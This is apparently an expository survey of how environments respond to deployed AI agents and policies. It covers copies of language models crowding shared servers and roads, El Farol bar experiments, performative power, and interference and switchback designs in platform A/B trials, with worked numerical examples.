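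| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different number for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Copies with identical prompts choose with identical probabilities, so if the probability of choosing A is close to 1, they all go there. A personal number gives each copy a different prompt. In an earlier test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7, and chose it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. On average, 2.7 of nine random numbers are above 0.7, so at that rate about 1.8 copies would choose B, which can process two jobs. When all of the copies in a group shared one number, they mostly made the same choice. Of Sol's 24 groups with a common number, 17 sent every request to A, and the other seven sent most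 of their requests to B. Haiku's choices did not depend on the number.

The groups with common numbers and the groups with different numbers received exactly the same prompts overall and differed only in which prompts appeared together. Sol chose A in 160 of 216 cases with common numbers and in 158 with different ones. A test that scored the agents one at a time would have rated the two arrangements equal, although one completed two more jobs per group.

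The researchers also predicted the average number of jobs completed in each test condition by assuming that copies choose independently once they have read the prompt. In the conditions where choices varied, the predicted averages typically differed from the actual ones by only 0.056 jobs. So copies can make the same choice without any hidden link between them. An evaluator can therefore use repeated runs of one prompt to predict how much groups with that prompt will complete on average, as long as the evaluator also models the capacity.

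Telling the agents how many competitors they had did not solve the problem. Haiku still chose A every time, and Luna shifted towards A with one layout of the status report and away from it with another. An explicit rule that assigned each agent to a server by its random number worked for Sol and Haiku, which completed 7.46 jobs. They fell short of eight because the random numbers did not always send exactly two agents to B.

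Haiku's agents still all chose server A when only six jobs remained or when there was time for another round, but every job finished because A alone had enough capacity. A developer with plenty of spare capacity may therefore never notice that the agents all make the same choice.

### The El Farol bar problem

In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described the same difficulty using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) restates the original problem. Each week, N people who cannot consult each other decide whether to go, knowing only the attendance in past weeks. Those who go enjoy themselves if attendance stays below a threshold and regret going otherwise. If everyone forecasts attendance in the same way, the forecast is wrong, because they all go when they expect a quiet evening and all stay home when they expect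 a crowd. The group does better when people use different rules or choose at random.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) models AI agents that share electricity or computing power. In each round, an agent requests one unit or holds back. It scores +1 for requesting when total demand is within capacity, +1 for holding back when demand exceeds capacity, and −1 otherwise. With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by tossing a fair coin, three or four of them would have requested a unit, overloading the system, in 31.25% of rounds (5/16). Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the comparison between larger and smaller models is weak, because the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities that the prompts gave the agents.

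Communication may not be enough to keep agents within a shared capacity limit. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) studies agents that can talk to each other and move around, and Mori and Johnson report that attendance in that study hovered slightly above the limit.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, varied the capacity C from one to six for a population of N = 7 agents. Most of the agents used very small language models that predicted the next attendance figure from recent ones, and separate code turned each prediction into a probability of requesting. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

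1. Independent coin tosses
2. Identical models that learn whether to follow or oppose their own predictions
3. Different models that do not learn
4. Different models that learn
5. Different models that learn and also join groups of agents with similar tendencies

When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the coin tosses caused the fewest overloads. When capacity was higher, levels 4 and 5 did best and almost never overloaded the system. The same crossover appeared with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to agents (C/N) determines whether sophistication helps or harms. He suggests that seven electric cars sharing two chargers should run simple, identical software, while seven cars sharing five chargers should run diverse models that learn.

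The coins are less simple than they sound, because Johnson set their probability of requesting to C/N. They therefore had the right answer about capacity built in. The level 5 agents, by contrast, sent only about three or four requests per round even when capacity was higher than that. Seven fair coins would do much the same, and it is easy to calculate how often they would overload the system:

| Capacity | Overloads with coins set to C/N | Overloads with fair coins |
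| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The two columns also cross when capacity is about half the population. At a capacity of one, Johnson's level 5 agents overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds, close to the 94% for fair coin flips. Much of the crossover may therefore come from agents that request about half the time, whatever the capacity. When capacity is plentiful, such agents rarely cause an overload, but they leave some capacity unused, which the overload rate does not count. The ratio of capacity to population still matters for testing, because the same agents could look safe with five chargers and fail with two.

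An agent tested alone would never overload a resource with a capacity of one or more, so the best policy in that test is to request every time. If all seven agents did this, they would overload the system in every round at every capacity Johnson tried. Individual scores can be misleading even when all the agents are tested together. An agent that makes no request during an overload is counted as winning, so at a capacity of one, the level 5 agents that followed their model's prediction won 84% of rounds even though the system was nearly always overloaded.

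### When a choice gains value as others make it

Roads and servers get worse as more agents use them. Feedback can also reinforce a choice, as with the two messaging services in the discussion of monotonicity. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, give the example of six scholars deciding whether to attend a conference. Scholar i values the trip itself at i, gains 0.5 for each other person who attends, and pays 4.4. If N others attend, the payoff is

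i + 0.5N − 4.4

Scholars 5 and 6 would go even if nobody else did. Their attendance makes the trip worthwhile for scholar 4 (4 + 1 − 4.4 = 0.6), and with scholar 4 going too, it becomes worthwhile for scholar 3 (3 + 1.5 − 4.4 = 0.1). Scholar 2 stays home because 2 + 2 − 4.4 = −0.4. If scholar 3 were tested alone, attending would score −1.4 and appear to be the wrong choice, although it scores 0.1 once the others have responded to each other.

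Liu and colleagues ran a larger version with 50 GPT-5 agents, whose values for attending ranged from 0 to 49. They asked each agent how many would take part at a given price p. If n agents attend, the least interested of them has a value of about 50 − n, and just breaks even when 50 − n + βn = p, where β is the gain from each other participant. Attendance is therefore about

n = (50 − p) / (1 − β)

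If the others' attendance stayed fixed, lowering the price by 1 would attract one more agent. With the feedback, it attracts a total of 1.33 more agents when β = 0.25 and 4 more when β = 0.75. In the second case, an evaluator who held attendance fixed would underestimate the effect of the price cut by a factor of four.

The agents' forecasts had a similar bias. They expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones, so they underestimated how strongly attendance depends on price. The root-mean-square error was 6.7 participants with β = 0.25 and 14.0 with β = 0.75. With a long record of steadily falling prices, the errors shrank to 2.5 and 5.0. When prices jumped up and down before settling, they were still 6.5 and 13.9 with the longest record. The agents may have left out part of the feedback or guessed towards the middle when unsure. These errors are in the agents' stated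 expectations, so they do not directly measure how much money or attendance a real market would lose.

Similarity between copies is an advantage when agents benefit from making the same choice. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, copies matched each other 72% of the time when matching was rewarded, compared with 31% for people. A model whose copies do badly at sharing roads could therefore do well at choosing a common meeting place or file format, and a single-agent test would reveal neither the weakness nor the strength.

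### How far the results carry over

These games are much simpler than real infrastructure. Real drivers can see traffic building up and change their route, and cloud services often spread out repeated requests at random. In the server experiment, crowding also did no harm when there was enough capacity or time. The experiments are good evidence that copies can crowd together even when each could do better alone, but the 95 minutes on the crowded road is not an estimate of the time a city would lose.

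The results also depend heavily on wording. All the road prompts asked agents to consider how others might react, which Ezaki and colleagues say may have encouraged the behaviour they found. One rephrasing of the warning lowered the average trip time to 83 minutes. In the El Farol game with three agents and a capacity of one, agents with cautious personalities exceeded capacity in 25% of rounds and those with optimistic personalities in 89%. The format of the same information can matter too. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents move around a circle after reading where the others were. Every GPT group synchronized when given numerical summaries, and none did when given histograms. Claude showed the reverse when the agents influenced each other strongly.

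This sensitivity makes it risky to generalise from any one prompt, but a company whose customers all use the same prompt still has the problem. That company can test the exact wording it plans to release, though the result might not hold if customers add their own instructions, which would probably make the agents less alike. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies agreed less often when given different personas.

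Differences between models also limit the findings. Only some models locked onto one road, and a personal number helped Sol and Gemini but not Haiku. Even the same model's results can change. Without the success record, Luna sent between 27% and 52% of its requests to server A depending on the test date, although the prompts were identical. A city or a cloud service would also have a mixture of models. Two different models made the same choice only 9% of the time when they were rewarded for choosing differently, so a mixture might cause less crowding, but the road experiment did not include one.

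Finally, the agents lost nothing when their trips took longer. The people on the roads earned more for shorter trips, while the agents only had an instruction to follow, and nobody intervened when they spent 100 days in a traffic jam. A company whose customers lost an hour every morning would soon hear complaints and change the software. But if the update reached every copy at once, it could move all of them to the other road, as the new broadcast did on day 31.

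## Where the feedback applies and where it fails outside markets

The agents on the two roads bought and sold nothing, so an environment can respond to a policy without a market. Trivedi and colleagues argue that this will happen wherever capable AI systems work among people. They think most AI development assumes, without saying so, that the world produces the same data whatever the agent does, that conditions after release match those in training, and that the agent is the only one pursuing a goal. But after a release, people change their habits, institutions rewrite their rules, and other programs are retrained. When an agent exploits a pattern in past data, it gives others a reason to break that pattern, and they do so sooner if the agent exploits it more heavily.

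Trivedi and colleagues call this property *self-undermining*. Let θ stand for the numbers that define the policy, J_train for its fixed-environment score and J_deploy for its deployment score. The property holds at θ when

∇J_train(θ) · ∇J_deploy(θ) < 0

This means that the small change to θ that raises the test score fastest also lowers the deployment score.

Some policies of the marketing agent that tired its customers are self-undermining, and others are not. If the agent sends x messages, its test score is x(12 − x) and its deployment score is x(12 − 2x). Each extra message raises both scores until the agent sends 3, but between 3 and 6 it raises the test score and lowers the deployment score. If each message reduced attention by 0.1 instead of 1, only policies between 5.45 and 6 messages would be self-undermining, and they would lose almost nothing, since an agent that sent 6 messages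 would score 32.4 in deployment when the best possible score is 32.7.

Trivedi and colleagues prove that the property holds if other actors best-respond to the policy, their responses vary smoothly with it, the policy's gains depend on those actors not changing their behavior, and their adaptation hurts the agent. If the response is also strong enough, it outweighs the direct gain from exploiting the pattern. This result is nearly true by definition. Adaptation also does not always hurt. In Lucas's tax credit example, firms that expected the credit to end made it more effective than a fixed model predicts. The proof therefore does not establish how strong real responses are.

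Trivedi and colleagues themselves expect the usual methods to stay effective in "narrow domains", and they list image recognition, protein folding and game-playing among the problems that larger models overcame. But they give no test for telling whether a domain is narrow. Breaking their argument into parts supplies one. A fixed-environment score misleads a developer only if all of these are true:

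1. Something that affects the outcome can change its behaviour.
2. It changes because of this policy, and not for some other reason.
3. The changes add up to enough to matter.
4. They happen within the period that the score is meant to cover.
5. They affect the quantity that the score measures.

If a developer can show that any one of them is false, a fixed test is good enough.

### How far one policy can move people

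Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a firm can change the behaviour of the people who use its service. Let z(u) be the data about person u today, and z_f(u) the data about the same person if the firm took action f. The firm's *performative power* is

P = max over f of the average over all u of E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

For a video service, z(u) could be the hours a viewer spends on one kind of video, and the distance could be the change in those hours. The definition does not use prices or depend on market boundaries, so it suits a hospital or a navigation app as well as a shop.

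Suppose a policy's score changes by at most L when the data move by one unit. If the test uses current data, releasing the policy can then change its score by at most L × P. Hardt and colleagues prove a related limit on what a firm gains by anticipating people's responses. A firm that ignores those responses and trains on data from any earlier release scores at most 4LP below the performatively optimal policy. Every release leaves the data within P of where they are now, so the data from two different releases are at most 2P apart, and a policy's score differs between them by at most 2LP. The proof applies this bound twice, once to the policy trained on old data and once to the optimal one, which gives 4LP.

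Suppose a marketing agent can send at most 6 messages, and each message lowers customers' attention by only 0.01. Its power P is 0.06, and L is 6 because each unit of attention is worth one cent per message. The test predicts 36 and the agent earns 35.64, so the error equals L × P exactly. The 4LP bound on the gain from anticipating the response is 1.44, but the actual gain is less than 0.01. A developer can therefore rule out the feedback when the bound is small, but a large bound does not show that the feedback matters.

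Researchers have measured this kind of power for search engines. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, online experiments showed that consistently moving the top search result down the page could divert as much as 66% of its clicks. They use this figure to estimate Google's influence over a price-comparison site. They assume that 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google, that the site is among the top two results for 70% of those visits, and that the effect is a fifth smaller than at the top position. Google could then redirect about 30% of the site's search traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 66%). Only the 66% was measured, and scaling it up from individual users to everybody also assumes that one person's clicks do not affect another's. That assumption is reasonable for searches over a short period but false for drivers choosing a road.

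### Many firms with little power each

A firm with almost no performative power can still face a greatly changed environment if other firms act the same way. Hardt and colleagues study a market in which many identical firms share a population equally. As the number of firms grows, each firm's power shrinks towards zero, and the equilibrium approaches the policy that would be performatively stable for a single firm serving everybody.

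To see the effect in the marketing example, suppose customers' attention is 12 minus the average number of messages the firms send, and each firm accounts for its own small influence on that average.

| Number of firms | Messages each firm sends | Each firm's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 18 |
| 2 | 3.43 | 17.6 |
| 10 | 3.87 | 16.5 |
| Very many | 4 | 16 |

With very many firms, any one firm that ran a trial would find that its messages have no effect on attention, even though attention has fallen from 12 to 8. Hardt and colleagues point out that the firms would regain the power of a monopoly if they colluded. In this example, they would then all send 3 messages. A developer that supplies the same agent to all the firms also has that power, whether or not it intends to use it, because one update changes what every firm does.

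### Why modest changes may provoke little response

Kitagawa and Martinalli trace the defence of using fixed models for modest policy changes to Christopher Sims and Tao Zha and to Juan Antolin-Diaz and colleagues. Central banks regularly surprise the public, and people revise their expectations only when the surprises stop looking ordinary.

A simple calculation shows how long that might take. Suppose ordinary surprises average zero with standard deviation σ, and a new policy adds δ to each of them. After n observations, the average surprise is about δ, with a random error of about σ/√n. The average is two standard errors away from zero when

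n = 4σ²/δ²

People need about 4 observations to notice a change as large as an ordinary surprise, 16 if it is half as large, and 400 if it is a tenth as large. For a bank that sets rates every quarter, 16 observations take four years. Because halving the change quadruples the observations needed to detect it, the economists' defence depends on both the size of the change and how long it lasts.

People notice an AI agent's habits sooner when it has many copies, because an encounter with any copy counts as an observation. Suppose a self-driving car gives way slightly more often than human drivers do, and other drivers need 400 encounters to notice. A driver who meets one such car a day would take more than a year to notice, while a driver who meets 40 a day would take ten days.

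The argument covers only responses that depend on noticing a new rule. A road fills up whether or not anyone has worked out why, and customers may tire of messages without thinking about the sender. The argument also fails when a small change crosses a threshold, as with the spam filter that switched on above 4 messages.

### Proofs, proteins, weather and video

A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if each step follows from fixed rules of logic. The feedback does not apply to an agent that writes such proofs, because nothing in its environment can change in response to it. A valid proof remains valid however many copies of the agent submit proofs. Feedback could return if the score counted published papers instead of accepted proofs, because journal editors who received thousands of machine-written papers might tighten their rules, although that is a conjecture.

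A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and a program's prediction does not affect how the chain folds. A test on known structures can therefore be trusted as long as future proteins resemble those in the test. But if laboratories rely on the program for easy proteins and measure only the hard ones, its accuracy on newly measured structures will fall even though every protein folds as before. *When Predictions Shape Reality* uses the term *covariate shift* for a change in the mix of cases that leaves the relationship between inputs and outcomes the same.

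In drug design, the responder could be bacteria, which evolve resistance to widely used antibiotics. Heavy use of a drug favours bacteria in which the protein it targets has changed, so a program's prediction of how well the drug fits that protein gradually stops applying to the bacteria that patients carry. This response depends on the policy and grows with its adoption, even though bacteria have no intentions and no market.

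Weather forecasting is the traditional example of prediction without feedback. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose work Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, argued that forecasts of social events interfere with themselves, unlike forecasts of natural events. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes feedback as less common in weather prediction than in medicine or product recommendation. Tomorrow's rain does not depend on today's forecast, so a record of past weather is a fair test of a rain forecast. The same record would be a poor test of a forecast of storm deaths, because a good warning leads people to leave. Climate forecasts may influence policies that alter the climate, but this takes decades, so it does not affect how next week's forecast scores.

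Epidemics fall between the two. Forecasts don't affect the virus itself, but they can affect whether people stay at home, and therefore how many become infected. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which people's reactions to forecasts changed how a disease spread.

Video compression involves people on a very large scale, but its score is stable because the original pictures stay the same however well the agent compresses them. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (2022) presents an agent that decides how coarsely to compress each frame, aiming for the best picture within a data limit. Rawat reports that on 3,062 test clips, the better of two versions needed 6.28% fewer bits than the standard encoder for the same quality, and that on part of YouTube's live traffic, the average reduction was 4%. The lower live figure is not evidence that the environment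 responded to the agent, because the two tests used different videos and measures.

The agent's reward during training did depend on its own policy. It received +1 when it beat a moving average of its past results on the same video and −1 when it did not, so the standard rose as the agent improved. The designers chose this so they would not have to set a separate penalty for every video that exceeded its data limit. The final test measured data use and picture quality, which were not scored against the agent's past results. A developer therefore cannot tell from this kind of training reward whether the environment will react after release.

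Viewers' behavior could affect the score if it measured YouTube's total traffic instead of the data in each video. If smaller files made video cheaper or smoother, people might watch more, and a 4.2% increase in viewing would cancel a 4% reduction in data per video. The published results don't show whether viewing changed.

### Cooling one building and cooling many

Large buildings often get their cooling from a chiller plant, which makes cold water and pumps it around. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of an agent on two such plants, one on a university campus and one in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the agent read about 50 measurements and chose 12 settings to minimize energy use within comfort and safety limits.

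The agent and the existing rule-based controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The agent saved 9% of the plant's energy at one site and 13% at the other.

The environment changed during these tests, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the agent. Dirt and mineral deposits gradually make chillers less efficient, and cleaning restores them at once. Temperature sensors drift until somebody recalibrates them. Luo and colleagues found these changes a serious obstacle to evaluation, because each policy had to run long enough to encounter a range of conditions. Newer data and longer trials are the right remedy because the environment is drifting, not responding to the agent.

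People did respond to the agent in a few ways. The engineers helped it by relaxing some limits that had turned out to be too tight and by improving the software that passed its commands to the equipment, which they did several times. They had also tuned the old controller to prepare the buildings for the trial, which made the agent look worse by comparison than it would in most buildings. Occupants could have responded too, by opening windows or adjusting thermostats, but they had little reason to because the agent kept them about as comfortable as the old controller did.

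Because the trials were live, the 9% and 13% figures already include the effects of whatever occupants did in those three months, apart from gradual changes that affected both controllers' days equally. The trials could not test one part of the environment, the electricity grid. The grid responds to demand, but one building is far too small to affect it, so the premise about size fails.

That premise could hold again for many buildings on one grid. Suppose electricity costs 70 per megawatt-hour in one hour and 80 in the next, and every extra megawatt of demand raises the price for that hour by 0.05. An agent that shifts one megawatt-hour of cooling from the more expensive hour to the cheaper one saves about 10. If 100 buildings do this, electricity costs 75 in both hours. If 300 do it, the price rises to 85 in the first hour and falls to 65 in the second, so each building pays 5 more for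 that cooling than before any of them shifted.

Trivedi and colleagues cite studies of automated devices that respond to grid signals. In one study's scenarios, many devices switched on together when electricity was cheap and off together when the price rose, which could make the grid unstable. Another study described demand that moved to a different hour instead of disappearing. Neither involved the agent that Luo and colleagues tested, which minimised energy use and did not consider prices. An agent that saves 9% of a plant's energy could go on saving 9% even with a million copies running, but the resulting saving in money or emissions would depend on the other copies.

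The energy savings could also be large enough to affect the grid. Luo and colleagues cite a figure of about 10% for space cooling's share of the world's electricity use, so a 9% to 13% cut across all space cooling would reduce total demand by about 1%. The agent saved least when the weather was hot and cooling demand was high, so the reduction on the hottest afternoons would probably be smaller than that average.

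### Traffic and hospitals

Road traffic meets all the conditions in theory. Drivers can change routes within minutes, they do so in response to advice, and travel time is what a routing agent tries to reduce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner argue, without measuring it, that a traffic service with millions of users can shape traffic significantly and that a competitor would weaken its influence by taking some of those users. In experiments with language models and people on two roads, groups of 20 and 50 responded strongly, which makes the mechanism credible but doesn't show how many minutes a real city gains or loses.

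In hospitals, doctors' responses to predictions can make a bad policy look accurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of a program that predicts which patients are likely to die. If doctors respond to a high predicted risk by replacing life-saving treatment with comfort care, the patient becomes more likely to die, and the death seems to confirm the prediction, so a developer who checked the program's accuracy after release would find no problem. This can happen even at a small scale, because the program acts on one patient at a time and a single doctor's decision can determine the outcome. The example is an illustration, like the paper's example of warnings that prevent patients from returning to hospital, so it does not show how often doctors act this way.

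### Software flaws

In computer security, some people respond to a newly found flaw by fixing it and others by exploiting it. Suppose an AI agent that audits software finds a serious flaw in a program that many websites use. The program's maintainers publish a fix, but attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, so websites that are slow to install it are in more danger than before.

A developer might score the agent by the number of known flaws it finds in a saved copy of the program. The fix does not affect that score, because the saved copy still contains the flaw. A website's owner cares instead about how many break-ins the audit prevents, which depends on how quickly maintainers write fixes, owners install them and attackers learn to use the flaws.

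It is harder to say that these people react to the agent, since a flaw found by a person could cause the same rush. The agent's effect comes from how many flaws it finds. If audits became cheap enough for everyone, maintainers and attackers would both know about more flaws, and which side gained more would depend on how fast each acted. This is conjecture. Trivedi and colleagues name cybersecurity as a field whose stability depends on a rough balance between attack and defence, but they do not measure how AI audits affect the number of break-ins.

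### Platforms that change their rules

Platforms also respond to AI-made content. Trivedi and colleagues describe how the first wave of language models brought large amounts of synthetic text, fake reviews and AI-generated images, and how major platforms introduced disclosure rules, labels and new detection systems in response. Some users then adapted by writing prompts that avoid keyword filters or by altering content to get past the detectors. This account does not measure how much the platforms' changes harmed any one AI system.

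Suppose a music streaming service reacts to a flood of AI-made tracks by leaving them all out of its recommendations. A developer who tested a music generator by asking listeners to rate its tracks might then be surprised by how few people hear them. The rule applies to every generator, including one with a hundred users that did nothing to cause it. The developer of that small generator can treat the rule as a fact about the environment and correct the score by adding it to the test, even though the rule is a response to what all the developers did together. The many small firms in the marketing example are in the same situation, because none of them has much power alone.

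Such rounds of adaptation can go on for decades, as they have between search engines and the tools that help websites rank higher. Trivedi and colleagues cite research describing how spammers exploited an early ranking method, the engines took countermeasures, and the spammers adapted again. A tool that scores well against last year's ranking method may therefore fail this year, partly because of other tools like it.

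A rule may exist only because breaking its spirit used to be too much trouble. The talk *AGI-Complete Evaluation* gives the example of an AI assistant that could book many restaurant tables for one dinner and cancel all but one. People could always have done that by phone, but hardly anyone bothered. Suppose an assistant books five tables and cancels four. If 1% of diners use it, restaurants lose about 4% of their bookings to cancellations. If 10% use it, they lose 29%, and if everyone does, 80%. At some point, restaurants would start charging for cancellations or stop taking bookings by phone, and the assistant's method would no longer work.

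According to the talk, such changes could take months or a few years, because each person who adopts a new habit gives others more reason to follow, and society could end up with better arrangements than before. This is conjecture about AI assistants, but it suggests that developers could usefully check whether a policy depends on an action that takes software little effort but took people a lot. If it does, records from before the policy's release will contain few signs of how others respond when everyone takes that action.

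### Skills and habits

People may also lose skills they leave to a machine. Trivedi and colleagues cite studies in which habitual users of satellite navigation formed weaker mental maps than people who found their own way, writers with a spell-checker paid less attention to spelling, and people who received suggested phrases wrote less varied text. The researchers call this pattern the "empirical signature" of self-undermining.

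The studies measured changes in people, however, not in how well the systems perform. A navigation app gives equally good directions to someone with a poor mental map. A program that suggests the next word probably becomes more accurate as its users' writing grows more alike, which would make its deployment score higher than its test score. These habits are evidence that people respond to a policy, but a policy is self-undermining only if that response also lowers its score.

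The loss of skill can matter if the score covers the person and the machine together. Suppose a program detects 90% of tumours in a set of scans, and a radiologist finds half of those it misses. Together they detect 95%. If years of relying on the program leave the radiologist able to find only a fifth of the missed tumours, the combined rate falls to 92%, while the program alone still detects 90%. These numbers are invented, and Trivedi and colleagues also present their account of radiologists losing practice as a scenario. A trial of a few weeks could not settle whether radiologists lose skill this way, because skills fade slowly and new radiologists take years to train.

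### Whether "economic" is the right dividing line

Feedback is easier to find in markets because competitors gain directly from adapting to one another, prices spread the effects of one firm's decision to many others, and agents are usually scored on money, which depends on what everyone else does. But some economic agents face almost no feedback. A trader who buys a few shares barely moves the price, and Meta's slightly adjusted bidding formula showed nearly the same gain before and after its launch, although that comparison was too imprecise to rule out a change. Feedback also occurs without any trade, as in traffic jams, overloaded servers and misleading hospital predictions.

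Morgenstern's distinction between natural and social events comes closer to marking where the feedback applies, because it separates weather from elections as well as from stock prices. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conjecture that every significant social prediction problem involves some feedback, but they stress that its strength depends on the predictor's scale, reach and visibility. Morgenstern's distinction fails for drug-resistant bacteria, which are natural but adapt to the drugs used against them. It also does not distinguish one routing agent from a million, despite the difference in scale.

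Asking who or what can adapt, and at what scale, gives better answers in most of these cases. It explains why a proof checker is safe at any scale, and why one building can ignore how the grid responds but a thousand buildings perhaps cannot. Scale should be measured relative to whatever responds. A hospital program can change the outcome for a single patient, whereas a video encoder can run on millions of videos without changing the pictures in them.

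These two questions leave out the choice of score. The same cooling agent's score is stable if measured in kilowatt-hours but may be unstable if measured in money. Likewise, the same auditing agent's score is stable on saved code but unstable if it counts break-ins prevented. Trivedi and colleagues expect fixed tests to keep working in narrow domains, but "narrow" is better understood as describing a particular score, for a given adoption share and period, than an industry or a type of task.

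## Evaluations that let the environment respond

Companies usually test a change on real users with a randomised trial, often called an A/B test. They give the new version to a random half of the users, keep the old version for the rest, and compare average outcomes. This works well when one user's version cannot affect another user's outcome. It can fail badly on a ride-hailing app, because both groups of riders compete for the same cars. Statisticians call this problem *interference*.

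Suppose 200 riders open an app in an hour when 80 cars are free. With the old app, half of them request a trip, so there are 100 requests for 80 cars and 40% of all riders get a ride. A new booking assistant raises the share who request a trip to 75%. If the company gives it to half of the riders, they send 75 requests and the other half send 50. Each of the 125 requests then succeeds with probability 0.64.

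| Riders who have the assistant | Share of them who get a ride | Share of the others who get a ride |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 40% |
| Half | 48% | 32% |
| All | 40% | – |

In the trial, 48% of riders with the assistant get a ride, compared with 32% of those without it, which suggests that the assistant increases rides by half. After a full release, there are 150 requests for the same 80 cars, and 40% of riders get a ride, the same share as before.

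Let T(a) be the average outcome for people who have the new version when a share a of the population has it, and C(a) the average for those who do not. The effect of full adoption is T(1) − C(0), but the trial estimates T(a) − C(a). The error is

[T(a) − C(a)] − [T(1) − C(0)] = [T(a) − T(1)] + [C(0) − C(a)]

In the example, each bracket on the right is 8 percentage points. Riders with the assistant do better than they would if everyone had it, and riders without it do worse than before the trial.

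A company can sometimes reduce the error by randomising cars instead of riders. If riders see only half of the cars through the new assistant, all 80 cars still find a passenger, so both groups of cars do equally well and the trial correctly shows no effect. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (Johari and Murthy, 2026) proves that in very unbalanced markets, randomising the scarcer side removes the main part of the bias under fairly mild conditions. This loses little precision, because the scarcer side limits the number of matches anyway. For more balanced markets, *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (Chawla and Syrgkanis, 2026) randomises both sides and calculates the effect in two ways. In the paper's simplified market, when the true effect is small, one result is too high and the other too low, apart from sampling error.

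A biased estimate can still lead to the right decision. *When Does Interference Matter?* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies changes that push bookings in the same direction however many listings are free. For such changes, the ordinary trial exaggerates the effect but doesn't raise the rate of false alarms, and it detects real effects more often than unbiased methods, which are much noisier. The company in the example would do no harm by releasing the assistant, though it would have wasted any money it paid for the promised extra rides. This result does not cover a pricing agent that cuts prices when drivers are plentiful and raises them when drivers are scarce. In such cases, Johari and colleagues find that the ordinary trial can do arbitrarily worse than an unbiased one. *Experimental Design for Matching* (2026) cites research on recommendation algorithms in which interference could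 reverse the sign of the estimate.

Interference can also hide an effect. On a video platform, a change to what viewers see may alter how creators behave. If a random half of all viewers get the change, every creator receives feedback from the same mix of viewers with and without it. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) points out that a comparison between creators would then show no effect, regardless of the true effect.

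### Randomising whole cities

If people within a city affect one another but people in different cities don't, a company can randomise by city. It gives the new policy to everyone in a randomly chosen half of the cities, waits for people to adapt, and compares the two groups. Both bracketed terms in the error formula are then close to zero, because each city has either full adoption or none.

The difficulty is the number of cities needed. Suppose trips grow at rates that vary between cities with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With five cities in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 3.2 points. Reducing that to 1 point takes 50 cities in each group, and even then a true effect of 2% would be barely detectable. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (Wen, Shi and colleagues, 2024)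 reports that effects in ride-hailing trials are typically between 0.5% and 2%.

Dividing each city into zones gives more units to randomise, but cars and riders then have fewer possible matches, so the trial tests the policy in a thinner market than the real one. Randomising cities also misses national responses, such as a competitor changing its fares everywhere or a government changing its regulations.

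### Alternating the policy over time

A *switchback* trial avoids the shortage of cities by using each city many times. Everybody in the city gets the new policy for a few hours, then everybody gets the old one, and so on. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how the ride-hailing company Lyft tested a learned system for matching drivers to riders:

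1. Divide the week into periods, separately for each region, and group them in pairs.
2. Choose the policy for the first period of each pair at random, and use the other policy in the second.
3. Reverse every choice in the following week, so that Monday at eight, for example, gets both policies.
4. Discard the data from just before and just after each switch.
5. Compare the averages of what remains.

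The fourth step matters because the effects of one policy carry over into the next period. Lyft's system positioned drivers better, but it could move them only by assigning them trips that happened to go the right way. Azagirre and colleagues found that most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, so measuring the settled market required periods of more than four hours. Such periods were unusually long for Lyft, and the trial had to run longer because fewer of them fit in a week.

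Periods that are too short can hide a policy's effect. Suppose a new policy eventually raises completed trips by 2%. The gain builds evenly over the three hours after the policy starts and fades evenly over the three hours after it stops. With three-hour periods, the gain averages 1% while the new policy is running and also 1% while the old one is running, so the trial shows no difference. With six-hour periods, the averages are 1.5% and 0.5%, so the trial shows half of the true effect. If the company discards the data from the first three hours of each six-hour period, it measures the full 2%.

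The 1.342% rise in driver income in DiDi's three-hour switchback trial was an average over five very different cities, according to *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022), the company's own account. Income rose by 1.98% and 1.26% in the two cities with the most calls, rose by 0.28% and 0.15% in two others, and fell by 0.74% in the fifth. The average weights cities by calls, and the first two had 86% of them. The paper suggests that sending the nearest driver already works well in small cities, where cars and riders are sparse.

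The right period length depends on the policy. *EXHOLD* (2026) describes a more recent DiDi system that decides whether to delay matching a driver with a rider in case a better match appears. DiDi tested it in 30-minute periods for 21 days in five Brazilian cities, starting in December 2025. A short delay in matching probably has briefer effects than a change in where drivers are, but 30 minutes would have been far too short for Lyft's system.

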